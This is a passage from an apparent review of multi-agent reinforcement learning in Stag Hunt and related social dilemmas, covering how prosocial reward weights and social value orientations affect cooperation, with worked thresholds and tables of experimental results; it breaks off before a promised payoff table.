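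Learning agents usually start by acting roughly at random, so each has a partner that hunts about half the time. In the example, hunting with such a partner yields less on average than foraging. Both agents therefore learn to forage more, which makes hunting even less attractive to the other. Researchers call this relative overgeneralization, because an agent judges an action by its average result with an exploring partner rather than by its possible result with a coordinated one. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two agents each control one coordinate of a shared position on a grid. The best position is (2, 2), but a small deviation by one agent brings a penalty of 10 there. Ordinary learners mostly settled at (4, 4), which is worse but less sensitive to a partner's exploration.

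In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) calculated an upper limit on the chance that policy-gradient learners find joint hunting. Such learners gradually shift probability towards actions that bring higher rewards. Joint hunting can emerge only if at least one learner's initial probability of hunting exceeds p*. If the initial probabilities are random, the chance of this in the example is 1 − 0.75², or 44%. If the penalty for hunting alone were 100 instead of 2, the chance would be 2%.

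Groups that have learned to hunt can also stop hunting. In a group of 100 selfish players who meet in random pairs, if everyone hunts, just over 25 have to switch by mistake before the rest prefer to forage, while about 75 have to switch the other way before a group of foragers prefers to hunt. When mistakes are rare, the change to hunting is far less likely, so over a long period the group mostly forages. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) likewise attributes the survival of the safe equilibrium among randomly perturbed learners to the losses players suffer when a partner deviates.

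### How a weight on the partner changes the threshold

An agent with w = 0.5 in effect maximises the pair's total reward. If its partner hunts, joining the hunt raises the total from −1 to 4. If its partner forages, hunting lowers the total from 2 to −1. The agent should therefore hunt when 5p ≥ 3(1 − p), which means the probability p that its partner hunts must be at least 0.375, half the threshold for a selfish agent.

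For any weight w, the threshold is

p* = [(m − g) − w(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

Because c is larger than g, the threshold falls as w rises. Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem follows from this: the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either player's weight on the other. The threshold reaches zero at

w̄ = (m − g) / (c − g),

and if either agent has at least this weight, joint hunting is the only stable outcome as long as neither player starts out completely certain of what the other will do. The result extends to games with more than two strategies, provided that every pair of strategies forms a generalized Stag Hunt.

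In the example, the threshold is 0.75(1 − w), so the safe equilibrium disappears only at w = 1. A forager gets 1 whether or not its partner hunts, so a lone hunter gets 3 less than it would by foraging and benefits nobody. An agent that puts any weight on its own reward therefore does better to forage if its partner is sure to forage. Two agents at w = 0.5, which is a full team reward for a pair, can still get stuck foraging. In the previous section's Stag Hunt, a forager got 3 if its partner hunted and 1 otherwise, so a lone hunter helped its partner and w̄ was only 1/3, which agrees with the self-interest level of 2/3.

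If both agents start with random probabilities of hunting and follow the exact gradient of their training reward, as in Tang and colleagues' analysis, one can calculate how much moderate prosociality improves the odds that both end up hunting. They do so when the sum of their starting probabilities exceeds the sum of their thresholds.

| Weights on the partner | Thresholds | Chance of joint hunting |
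|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.375 and 0.75 | 38% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.375 | 72% |

Real learners take noisy steps and seldom start out spread so evenly, so the direction of the effect matters more than the exact percentages. There is also a more general reason to expect w = 0.5 to help. If the partner explores by picking each action half the time, a mismatch is equally likely whichever action the agent picks, and every mismatch gives the same total reward, c + g. The agent's choice then matters only when the actions match, and joint hunting always gives a higher total than joint foraging. An agent at w = 0.5 therefore prefers to hunt with such a partner in every generalized Stag Hunt, however large the penalty.

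A prosocial agent can benefit even by its own selfish standard. Both players prefer joint hunting, so if one agent's willingness to hunt draws the other in, each gets 2 instead of 1. An owner who cares only about their own agent's return may then still want to make it prosocial. (In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the partner could simply exploit it.)

Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, found a similar benefit in an evolutionary simulation with 10,000 agents. Each agent inherited a weight on others' payoffs and chose actions according to it, but reproduced according to the game's original payoffs. Although the population began entirely selfish, in the Stag Hunt it came to consist of agents with weights above w̄, who always cooperate. These agents knew each other's weights and went straight to an equilibrium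 of their transformed game, so the simulation shows that such a preference can benefit agents, but not that agents who must learn about each other will discover joint hunting.

### Experiments with pairs and groups

Peysakhovich and Lerer first trained policy-gradient agents on the matrix game with the example's payoffs, varying the penalty for hunting alone. They compared selfish agents with prosocial agents (w = 0.5). Selfish pairs did badly when the penalty was high. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed joint hunting.

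They then placed five agents on a network. Each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four outer agents are linked only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little influence, and sometimes even several did not help.

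The thresholds explain the difference. An outer agent in the star has a single neighbour, so hunting is its best response once the central agent hunts reliably. In the fully connected network, each agent has four neighbours. With a penalty of −2, hunting is a selfish agent's best response only if at least three of them hunt, so one prosocial neighbour is not enough.

In the weakest-link game, even five prosocial agents failed. Each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives

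A × lowest effort in the group − own effort.

Everyone does best if all five agents choose an effort level of 5, but any effort level they all share is an equilibrium (provided the multiplier A is greater than 1). Peysakhovich and Lerer ran each setting 100 times. The agents coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when A was high and all five were prosocial.

Extra effort increases an agent's reward only if all four of the others make it too. If they choose at random, the chance that they all pick 5 is 1 in 1,296, so an exploring agent's last unit of effort is almost always wasted. Prosociality does little to change this. Blending an agent's reward equally with the group average reduces the perceived loss per unit of effort from 1 to 0.6, which has the same effect on incentives as raising A by two thirds. That cannot make up for a 1 in 1,296 chance unless A is enormous.

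### Four games with longer strategies

In the remaining experiments, pairs of agents had to learn sequences of moves. Three of the games take place on a 5 × 5 grid, and the fourth is an adaptation of the Atari game Pong in which agents learn from raw pixels.

| Game | Reward for cooperating | Safe alternative | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | 5 each for stepping on the stag together | Collect plants worth 1 | An agent that meets the stag alone loses points |
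| Harvest | 2 each when either agent picks a mature plant | Pick young plants, worth 1 to the picker | The partner picks the plant too early |
| Escalation | 1 each for every marked square they step on together | Stop after a short streak | If one agent leaves, the other loses points in proportion to the streak |
| Escalation Pong | 1 each whenever a paddle hits the ball | Keep rallies short | If one agent misses, the other loses points in proportion to the rally |

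Prosocial preferences helped pairs coordinate in all four games, but by different amounts. In Harvest, one prosocial agent was enough to bring a benefit. In Markov Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference, and even when both agents were prosocial, the improvement was among the weakest. Harvest also showed little improvement when the risk was extremely high.

Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference between the two games to what agents come across while exploring. In Harvest, agents that move at random often run into mature plants and discover that these are worth more. Once one agent waits, the other can easily learn to wait as well. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves towards the nearest agent, and the hunt succeeds only if the other agent wanders onto the same square at the same moment. Usually the chased agent meets the stag alone and loses points, so even a prosocial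 agent learns to stay away. If both are prosocial, each also has a reason to join the other and spare it that loss. When Peysakhovich and Lerer made the stag run away instead, agents never learned to hunt because they almost never reached it together.

Trying to coordinate is also less risky in Harvest than in Markov Stag Hunt. Suppose an agent at w = 0.5 is next to a young plant in Harvest. Picking it adds 1 to the pair's total. Waiting adds 4 if either agent later picks the mature plant, and still adds 1 if the partner picks it early. The pair loses by waiting only if the plant dies before anyone reaches it, so the agent needs little trust in its partner. In Markov Stag Hunt, approaching the stag alone always reduces the total. Changing how long plants stay young in Harvest is similar to changing the penalty in the matrix game, since both alter what uncoordinated agents earn without changing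 the reward from either equilibrium.

In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality. Agents can cooperate for one or more steps, and each extra step is only slightly riskier than the last, so a small increase in willingness to cooperate can lengthen the streak a little. In Markov Stag Hunt, by contrast, the main choice is whether to hunt at all.

Peysakhovich and Lerer mention two conditions under which prosocial training can backfire. One is the noise that shared rewards add, which matters most when an agent's actions barely affect its partner. The other is a partner that does not adapt. Suppose that in the matrix example the partner hunts half the time and never changes. This is enough for an agent at w = 0.5 to choose hunting, which earns it 0 on average, whereas a selfish agent forages and earns 1. All the partners in these experiments were learning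 from scratch, so the results provide little evidence about partners with settled habits.

### Changing the rewards temporarily

Tang and colleagues later tested reward sharing in Monster-Hunt, an adaptation of Markov Stag Hunt in which the safe option (apples) is worth 2 instead of 1. They concluded that a shared reward was insufficient for such games. Their alternative trains many pairs of agents, each on a random variation of the game's rewards. It then picks the pair that earns the most under the original rewards and trains it further on those rewards. In Monster-Hunt, some variations removed both the penalty for meeting the monster alone and the reward for apples, so agents could practise chasing the monster without losing reward. After the final training stage, pairs consistently learned to meet first and then approach the monster together.

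The comparison used only three training runs per method, but the gap was large, as expected if exploration is the main obstacle. A shared reward makes agents value joint hunting more once they find it, but they must still discover it through exploration. In the matrix Stag Hunt, Tang and colleagues prove that N random variations produce joint hunting with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, which is over 99% when N = 10.

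Their results in Agar.io, where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones, were more favourable to sharing. Two learning agents could surround prey together, but the larger could also eat the smaller. In the standard version, a shared reward produced the most cooperation of the methods compared. Further training on individual rewards then raised an agent's average return from 3.8 to 4.3. In a version without a penalty for losing mass, a shared reward led the smaller agent to wait in a corner for the larger one to eat it.

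The improvement after agents returned to individual rewards suggests that agents in a Stag Hunt may need prosocial preferences only temporarily. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents would start defecting again after the same change.

### Other ways to reach the better equilibrium

Several recent methods change how agents respond to uncertainty without changing their preferences. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes updates that give more weight to an action's good outcomes, which makes agents less likely to abandon a joint plan because of a partner's early mistakes. In a Stag Hunt played over many steps, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports team returns near 60 for less risk-averse agents and near 20 for the most risk-averse. Tolerance for risk thus helps agents learn to hunt together, but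 the less risk-averse agents' returns fell sharply when the experimenters disturbed a partner's behaviour, while those of the most risk-averse barely changed.

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm meant to preserve cooperation with an unpredictable partner. It makes smaller updates after hunting when the partner's recent behaviour has been erratic, so a few bad hunts change the agent's policy less. Trained against a randomly varying partner, the agent hunted more than 92% of the time, compared with roughly 63% to 75% for PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that agents do not need prosocial preferences to sustain cooperation, but they did not test prosocial agents; PPO was the only outside method they ran. More hunting was also not necessarily better. If the partner hunted half the time on average, foraging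 would have earned 2 per round and hunting 0 under the paper's Stag Hunt payoffs (5 for joint hunting, 2 for foraging and −5 for hunting alone).

*Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a team reward, because it trains agents to maximise the sum of everyone's expected returns while limiting each agent's regret, meaning how much it could have gained by switching actions. In the matrix Stag Hunt, these agents consistently reached joint hunting, while the standard methods tended towards the safe option. The method requires a central network that sees all agents' observations and actions during training, so an owner who controls only one agent cannot use it. Training also begins with forced exploration, and Lee and colleagues did not test the parts separately in the Stag Hunt, so the regret limit may not be what led to joint hunting.

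The difficulty of a test depends heavily on its payoffs. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reports that three methods reached joint hunting in all 30 runs of a game with payoffs of 5 for joint hunting, 3 for foraging beside a hunter, 2 for joint foraging and 0 for hunting alone. The threshold in this game is exactly 0.5, so foraging is not risk-dominant, and success here is weak evidence of success in games with a threshold of 0.75 or more.

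In large populations, the number of agents changed matters as well as the size of the change. *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) considers agents that always cooperate. Everyone else is guaranteed to follow only if these agents' share of the population exceeds the tipping point. A smaller group can make a chance shift to cooperation more likely but cannot guarantee it.

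Mohammadi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents with different attitudes to risk. They prove that making some agents more willing to take risks ensures joint hunting in the long run if both the share of agents changed and the size of the change are large enough. A large value of one can't make up for too small a value of the other. In their example, joint hunting pays 4, joint foraging 2, foraging beside a hunter 3 and hunting alone 0. If 30% of the population is risk-seeking and the rest risk-averse, the risk-seeking agents can settle on hunting and the risk-averse agents on foraging. The average payoff is then 1.97, slightly less than the 2 everyone would get if they all foraged.

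A prosocial minority could get stuck in the same way. In this game, an agent at w = 0.5 hunts if at least one sixth of the population does, while a selfish, risk-neutral agent hunts only if at least two thirds do. If the 30% were prosocial and already hunting, they would keep hunting and the selfish majority would keep foraging. The hunters would earn 1.2 on average and the foragers 2.3.

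## Populations with mixed orientations

Most of the experiments so far gave every agent in a group the same weight on others' rewards. McKee and colleagues gave the members of a population different orientations, and concluded that this variety led agents to learn more general and more successful policies. Their study is the main evidence that diverse preferences help learning agents cooperate.

### The reward, step by step

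They used the penalty form of SVO, in which each agent has a target for how its own reward should compare with the others'. The training reward for each step of the game takes four calculations:

1. Keep running averages of the agent's own recent reward and of the other agents' mean reward. Agents seldom eat on the same step, so without averaging the comparison would swing wildly.
2. Divide the others' average by the agent's own. The reward angle is the angle whose tangent is this ratio. If the agent has been eating at a rate of 50 apples per episode and the others at 100, the ratio is 2 and the angle is about 63°.
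3. Find the gap between the reward angle and the agent's target. For a target of 75°, the gap is about 12°.
4. Multiply the gap by a fixed penalty strength and subtract the result from the reward the agent received on that step.

The penalty strength was 0.1 in Cleanup and 0.2 in HarvestPatch, the version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. Assuming the angle is in radians, a gap of 12° is about 0.2, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.04 per step in HarvestPatch. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the penalty adds up to the reward from 40 of the 50 apples the agent ate.

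The next table compares the penalty with a weighted sum for an agent at 45°, using the HarvestPatch penalty and totals for a whole episode.

| Own apples | Others' average | Reward angle | Training reward with penalty | Training reward with weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 45° | 100 | 141 |
| 100 | 200 | 63° | 36 | 212 |
| 200 | 100 | 27° | 136 | 212 |
| 200 | 200 | 45° | 200 | 283 |

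If the others' harvest doubles while the agent's stays the same, the weighted sum rises from 141 to 212, but the reward with the penalty falls from 100 to 36. An agent with a 45° target therefore has a reason to stop others from harvesting more than it does, even when their gains don't reduce its own harvest. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* treats altruism and fairness as separate motives, combining a weighted sum with a preference for fairness.

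### Uniform and mixed populations

Each population had 30 agents, and the training program drew five at random to play together in each episode. McKee and colleagues trained 12 homogeneous populations per game, four each at 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 heterogeneous populations per game, drawing the agents' targets from normal distributions with means of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° and four standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°, with four populations for each combination of mean and standard deviation.

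They chose the penalty strengths by training uniform altruistic populations (all at 90°) and picking the value that gave the highest collective return. If anything, this gave the uniform altruists an advantage in the later comparison of returns. The table shows averages after training, with standard deviations of the returns in brackets.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
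|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (102) | 0.90 | −10 (12) | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 (52) | 0.97 | 1 (2) | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 (248) | 0.29 | 564 (235) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 (575) | 0.90 | 0 (6) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 (107) | 0.94 | 2 (2) | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (236) | 0.95 | 6 (7) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (122) | 0.91 | 319 (335) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (233) | 0.76 | 1,939 (561) | 0.87 |

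In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists collected the most, but a small part of the population got most of it. The mixed 75° populations collected a quarter less but divided it far more evenly. In Cleanup, the mixed 75° populations had more than three times the altruists' return and about twice their equality score. Equality scores mean little for the Cleanup populations whose total return was close to zero.

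McKee and colleagues compared median returns to capture both aims in one number. In HarvestPatch, the average median was 27.8 in heterogeneous populations and 15.8 in homogeneous ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, it was 14.4 in heterogeneous populations and 4.2 in homogeneous ones (p = 0.020).

These medians fit the collective returns if each total covers all 30 members of a population, but look far too small if only five agents shared it. With 30 members, the heterogeneous populations would have averaged about 27 apples per agent in HarvestPatch and 15 in Cleanup, close to the reported medians. An agent in a uniform altruistic HarvestPatch population would have averaged 52 apples per episode. The median in those populations was probably only about 6, since the selfish and 45° populations, which were nearly equal, must have had medians of around 20.

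### Why identical altruists split into servers and receivers

An agent with a reward angle above 45° earns less than the average of the other agents. Not every agent in a group can do this at once, so if every agent's target is 90°, they cannot all reach it.

Suppose five such agents play together. If they all earn the same, each has a reward angle of 45° and misses its target by 45°, for a total gap of 225°. If one agent earns everything, the other four have reward angles of 90° and meet their targets exactly, while the earner misses by 90°, so the total gap is only 90°. Extreme inequality therefore satisfies the group's preferences better than equality does.

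McKee and colleagues explain that the split arose because most altruists served the others, while a few specialised in receiving, against their own preferences. They class this as a variant of the lazy agent problem, although the servers do the public work and neglect only their own harvest. They also point out that interdependence theory had anticipated the difficulty. According to that theory, when one member of a pair acts to benefit its partner, the partner often does better by following its own payoffs than by being equally generous.

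The formula also shows how identical learners can diverge. Suppose the other agents in HarvestPatch average 50 apples per episode, roughly the average in the altruistic populations. An agent's training reward then depends on its own harvest as follows, again assuming angles are in radians.

| Own apples | Penalty, 90° target | Penalty, 75° target | Weighted sum, 75° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −52 | 48 |
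| 13 | −38 | 12 | 52 |
| 50 | −107 | −55 | 61 |
| 100 | −121 | −69 | 74 |
| 200 | −65 | −13 | 100 |
| 300 | 19 | 71 | 126 |

With a 90° target, an agent gains by eating less if it eats fewer than about 87 apples, and by eating more if it eats more than that. Small chance differences early in training can therefore lead one agent to eat less and an identical one to eat more. Under the weighted sum, eating another apple never lowers an agent's utility if nobody else loses by it, so this cause of divergence is absent.

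A population of 30 would have the equality score of 0.29 if about nine agents shared the whole harvest equally and the other 21 got nothing. A random group of five would then include one or two of those nine on average. This probably helps explain the altruists' large harvest, because one or two agents eating are less likely to strip the patches than five.

An agent with a 75° target also does badly in the middle of the range, but its best low harvest is 13 apples instead of zero. The agent meets its target when it earns 27% of what the others earn on average. Below that level, eating an apple both adds to its reward and reduces its penalty.

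The target makes no difference to the incentives of an agent that has not fallen so far behind. The penalty grows in proportion to the gap, so moving one degree closer to the target brings the same benefit whether the target is 75° or 90°. In effect, the target sets the point at which an agent stops giving way. An agent with a target of 65° stops when it earns 47% of the others' average, one with a target of 85° stops at 9%, and one with a target of 90° never stops. Reward angles fluctuate during play, so real agents will sometimes cross these points, but the calculation suggests that the main benefit of targets below 90° is that servers keep something for themselves.

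### What agents with higher targets did

McKee and colleagues then looked at behaviour within one mixed population per game, chosen from those with high returns. Both populations had a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. The researchers recorded 100 episodes and related each agent's target to its behaviour.

An agent with a target 10° higher tended to have a reward angle about 15° higher in HarvestPatch and 21° higher in Cleanup. The reward angles were still lower than the targets overall, so the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than specified.

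In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch uneaten. An abstention score measuring this restraint was 1 if an agent never ate a last apple, and it dropped more for last apples eaten early in the episode, when the patch could still have produced many more. Each 10° increase in target was associated with a score about 0.065 higher. Agents with higher targets also kept slightly farther from the others, which makes it less likely that several agents will empty a patch together.

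In Cleanup, agents with a 10° higher target removed about 17 more units of pollution per episode. Agents with higher targets also left for the river while more apples were still in view, even after controlling for how often each agent went there. By cleaning before the orchard was empty, they kept the apples growing.

The agents thus divided the work roughly according to their targets. Variety might help here because identical altruists have to split into servers and receivers by chance, whereas varied targets determine in advance who will give way the most. But this evidence is about how high each agent's target is, and it would look much the same if the population did well just because most of its targets were high rather than varied.

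### Was it the spread or the average?

Uniform populations at 90° and mixed populations around 75° differ in both the average target and the spread of targets. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so they could not tell which difference mattered.

The average orientation could plausibly explain the higher equality by itself. A target of 90° is the only one an agent can meet by eating nothing. In a uniform group of five at 75°, the gaps between the agents' actual and target angles add up to 150° if everyone earns the same and 135° if one agent earns everything, so an extreme split gains them little. Uniform 75° agents would also stop giving way once their earnings fell to 27% of the others' average. They might well have shared rewards more equally than the 90° agents, even without any diversity.

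The experiment allows a fair comparison at 45°, the only mean that the mixed and uniform populations shared. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations averaged 764 and the uniform ones 666. The difference of 98 is less than half the standard deviation among the mixed populations, and a t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.15. Equality was 0.95 in the mixed populations and 0.97 in the uniform ones. In Cleanup, the mixed populations collected 6 apples and the uniform ones 1, so both failed almost completely.

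The mixed populations also covered a fairly narrow range of orientations. Even in the widest distribution around 75°, fewer than one in 200 draws falls below 45°. These populations combined strong altruists with somewhat weaker ones and contained hardly any agents that a psychologist would call selfish.

The tests on median returns pool all 12 homogeneous populations and compare them with all 80 heterogeneous ones. Both pools have an average target of 45°, but this does not balance the comparison because returns do not rise evenly with the target. In Cleanup, the 16 populations with a mean around 75° produced about 86% of the combined return of all 80. The Cleanup test therefore mostly compares populations with a mean of 75° to those at the extremes of 0° and 90° and to a 45° population that collected almost nothing.

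A better test of spread compares heterogeneous populations with the same mean. McKee and colleagues fitted a model that allowed the effect of spread to depend on the mean. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread was associated with a higher median return when the mean was high (p = 0.030). In Cleanup, the same effect was not significant (p = 0.30), although mixed populations had their largest advantage in that game. The HarvestPatch result is some evidence that variety helps, but it is a single modest effect that would not remain significant after a simple correction for testing two games.

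The uniform populations that Guo and colleagues trained with the same penalty show how much a high target can achieve without any variety.

| Game | All 45° | All 67.5° | All 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Harvest, closed map | 75 | 299 | 310 |

Most of the gain comes from raising the uniform target from 45° to 67.5°, as it did in Guo and colleagues' Clean Up game. This weakens the argument that populations need diversity to reach high returns. However, uniform 90° populations had the highest return in all nine of their games, so these results do not explain why a mean of 75° should beat a uniform 90° in Cleanup. The spread of targets may have contributed. The studies also differed in learning algorithm, map and group size. Guo and colleagues did not report equality scores, so their results cannot show whether a high uniform target below 90° prevents the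 split.

Extreme altruism had another drawback. On the open Harvest map, agents at 90° collected 255 apples and left about 38 uneaten, compared with 420 collected and 24 uneaten for agents trained on a team reward. The altruists sometimes left apples for others to pick, and the group lost part of its harvest as a result.

### Median return and general policies

McKee and colleagues also concluded that agents from heterogeneous populations learned more general policies. They inferred this from median return, reasoning that specialised servers and receivers do the same thing regardless of who else is in the group. Since the program drew a new group for each episode, a high median shows that a typical agent earned well across varied groups. But every group came from the population the agent had trained with, and the researchers did not test agents with unfamiliar partners.

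A low return also does not necessarily mean that a policy is narrow. A server with a 90° target that eats nothing may be doing exactly what it was rewarded for in training, perhaps with considerable skill. To find out whether it can adapt, one would have to place it among unfamiliar agents with different habits and see whether its behaviour changes, as later experiments on varied training partners did.

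### Later experiments

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with matched averages and reported both return and equality. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, repeat the conclusion in their overview, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, but add no new data. They suggest that evolution may favour varied orientations because diverse populations do so well.

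The nearest matched control comes from McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained four-agent HarvestPatch populations with the penalty form of SVO. In some populations all four targets were 45°. In others they were 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, which also average 45° but are spread much more widely than the targets in the 2020 experiments.

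The study measured expected action variation, roughly the probability that two agents from the population choose different actions in the same situation. It was 0.37 in the mixed populations and 0.30 in the uniform ones (five runs each, p < 0.001). Populations without SVO also scored 0.30. Varied orientations therefore led to more varied behaviour, but the study does not compare the rewards of the mixed and uniform populations, so it does not show whether the variety was useful.

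A separate experiment in the same study gives reason for doubt, because more varied behaviour brought no benefit by itself in HarvestPatch. As populations without SVO grew from one agent to eight, expected action variation rose from 0 to 0.49, while average reward fell slightly from 192 to 184, well within the variation between runs. Variety that comes from different preferences could still have other effects. Larger and more diverse populations did produce better agents in the cooking game Overcooked and in Capture the Flag.

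Madhushani and colleagues trained populations with targets from −15° to 90° using the weighted sum. In Externality Mushrooms, agents with low angles ate more of the mushrooms that benefit only the eater or harm the supply, and agents with high angles ate more of those that benefit others. This extends the link between orientation and behaviour to another game and another form of SVO. But the comparison populations were selfish, so this experiment could not isolate the effect of the spread of orientations either. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) likewise describes a limited understanding of how different moral preferences develop together in mixed populations.

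### Different roles without different preferences

A group may need its members to behave differently without needing them to have different preferences. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out when a team benefits from different roles. In their model, agents divide their effort among several tasks. One function turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and another combines the scores into a team reward.

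Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If a task's score is the largest effort any agent gives it, two agents that both split their effort equally earn 0.5, while two that specialise in different tasks earn 1. If the score is the average effort, both arrangements earn 0.5. More generally, Amir and colleagues prove that having different roles helps when the task score rewards concentrated effort, except when the best uniform plan puts everyone on one task, and that it never helps when the score rewards evenly spread effort.

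In Cleanup, agents waste time walking between the river and the orchard, so a group benefits from some division of labor. Agents with the same orientation can still divide the work. Amir and colleagues found that separate policy networks lost their advantage when agents had rich enough observations, because agents with identical networks could then take different roles in different situations. Identical agents might clean when they are near the river, eat when they are near the apples, and switch roles as they move.

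Agents can also learn their orientations along with their roles. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023) reports that this produced a stable division of labour and solved the dilemma in three tasks. It also warns that fixed roles may be unfair, because some agents receive less reward from the environment than others.

Differences in learning rate can also affect whether a population cooperates. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies populations of purely selfish agents in a repeated social dilemma. When all agents learn at the same rate, they can lose the habits that support cooperation and end up always defecting. When learning rates vary, slow learners keep returning cooperation for cooperation while the rest of the population becomes less forgiving. The slow learners' strategies can later lead the population to generous tit-for-tat,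 which usually copies the partner's last move but sometimes forgives a defection. Since the agents all have the same preferences, the benefit clearly comes from the mixture of learning rates.

### When a mixture does harm

Adding altruists to a selfish population can make it worse off. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) measures this with a perversity index, which compares welfare in the mixed population with welfare if everyone were selfish. In the previous section's Stag Hunt, the prosocial minority lowered average welfare by continuing to hunt while everyone else foraged.

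*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) models drivers choosing routes through a road network. Some care only about their own travel time, and others also consider the delay they cause. For a broad class of networks and travel times, the worst outcome with a mixture of drivers is worse than the worst outcome when all are selfish. In the cases where the study can bound the harm, the harm is greatest when half the traffic is selfish.

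These are worst cases. On some simpler networks, even a minority of altruists is guaranteed to help. The guarantee requires that travel times rise linearly with traffic and that every driver can use every road.

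## Training against partners with varied orientations

An agent that always trains with the same partners can come to depend on their habits and do badly with new partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), which describes the test games used in several of the earlier experiments, warns that researchers who skip tests with unfamiliar partners may mistake this dependence for progress. Agents with different orientations behave in more varied ways than identical ones, so they might make better training partners. Madhushani and colleagues tested this by training a selfish agent with partners that had different SVO angles, then testing it with new partners without further learning (a zero-shot test).

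### From varied partners to strangers

The experiment had three stages:

1. A group of agents learned together, each with its own angle. The angles were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in the two-player games, with a fifth agent at 90° in the five-player Externality Mushrooms.
2. The experimenters froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent against them. This agent, the responder, tried to learn a best response to whichever partners it met.
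3. They froze the responder too and placed it with Melting Pot's test partners.

For comparison, they trained other responders against partners that were all selfish. They ran everything with three random seeds.

The two-player games were versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma played on a map. Players collect green tokens, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, each player's share of green tokens serves as its probability of cooperating, and both receive the expected payoff. A player with four green tokens and one red one has an 80% probability of cooperating. After each encounter, both players start collecting again, so they can meet many times in an episode.

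Partners with higher angles collected a larger share of green tokens, while the selfish partners in each game behaved much alike. The varied group therefore exposed the responder to a wider range of behavior.

Each two-player game had ten test scenarios. Some test partners always cooperated or always defected. In six scenarios the partner reacted to the responder, for example by playing tit-for-tat or by defecting permanently after the responder had defected once or twice. The four scenarios in Externality Mushrooms placed one or two copies of the responder among cooperators or defectors.

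The table shows scores averaged over scenarios, scaled so that the best agent in each scenario gets 1 and the worst gets 0. "Earlier versions" means that the responder also trained against its partners as they were at the start and partway through their own training. The last column shows agents trained directly on the test scenarios, as a rough upper limit.

| Game | Varied partners | Selfish partners | Varied, with earlier versions | Selfish, with earlier versions | Ordinary selfish agent | Trained on the test |
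|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 | 0.850 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.660 | 0.900 |

Responders trained with varied partners did better than those trained with selfish partners in two of the table's eight comparisons, by 0.020 in the Stag Hunt and 0.007 in Externality Mushrooms. They did worse in the other six, by 0.017 to 0.082. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, they did worse even than an ordinary selfish agent that had never trained as a responder.

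The lead in the Stag Hunt is also too small to be strong evidence. Madhushani and colleagues report no error bars for these scores, but the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a rough idea of the noise. All four kinds of responder defected there whatever their partner did, yet their scores ranged from 0.702 to 0.783, a difference four times the lead in the Stag Hunt. Madhushani and colleagues could not explain this difference, which may come from chance or from how efficiently the agents collected tokens.

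In Externality Mushrooms, including earlier versions of the training partners helped far more than varying the partners' orientations did. Adding the earlier versions raised the score by 0.145 when partners had varied orientations and by 0.234 when they were selfish. Madhushani and colleagues conclude that responders benefit from meeting less skilled partners in training. In the two-player games, however, adding earlier versions lowered the score slightly in five of the six comparisons.

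### When the best reply depends on the partner

Training with varied partners can teach an agent to adapt only if its best reply depends on the partner. The next table shows the responder's payoffs and best reply to a partner that cooperates with a fixed probability p.

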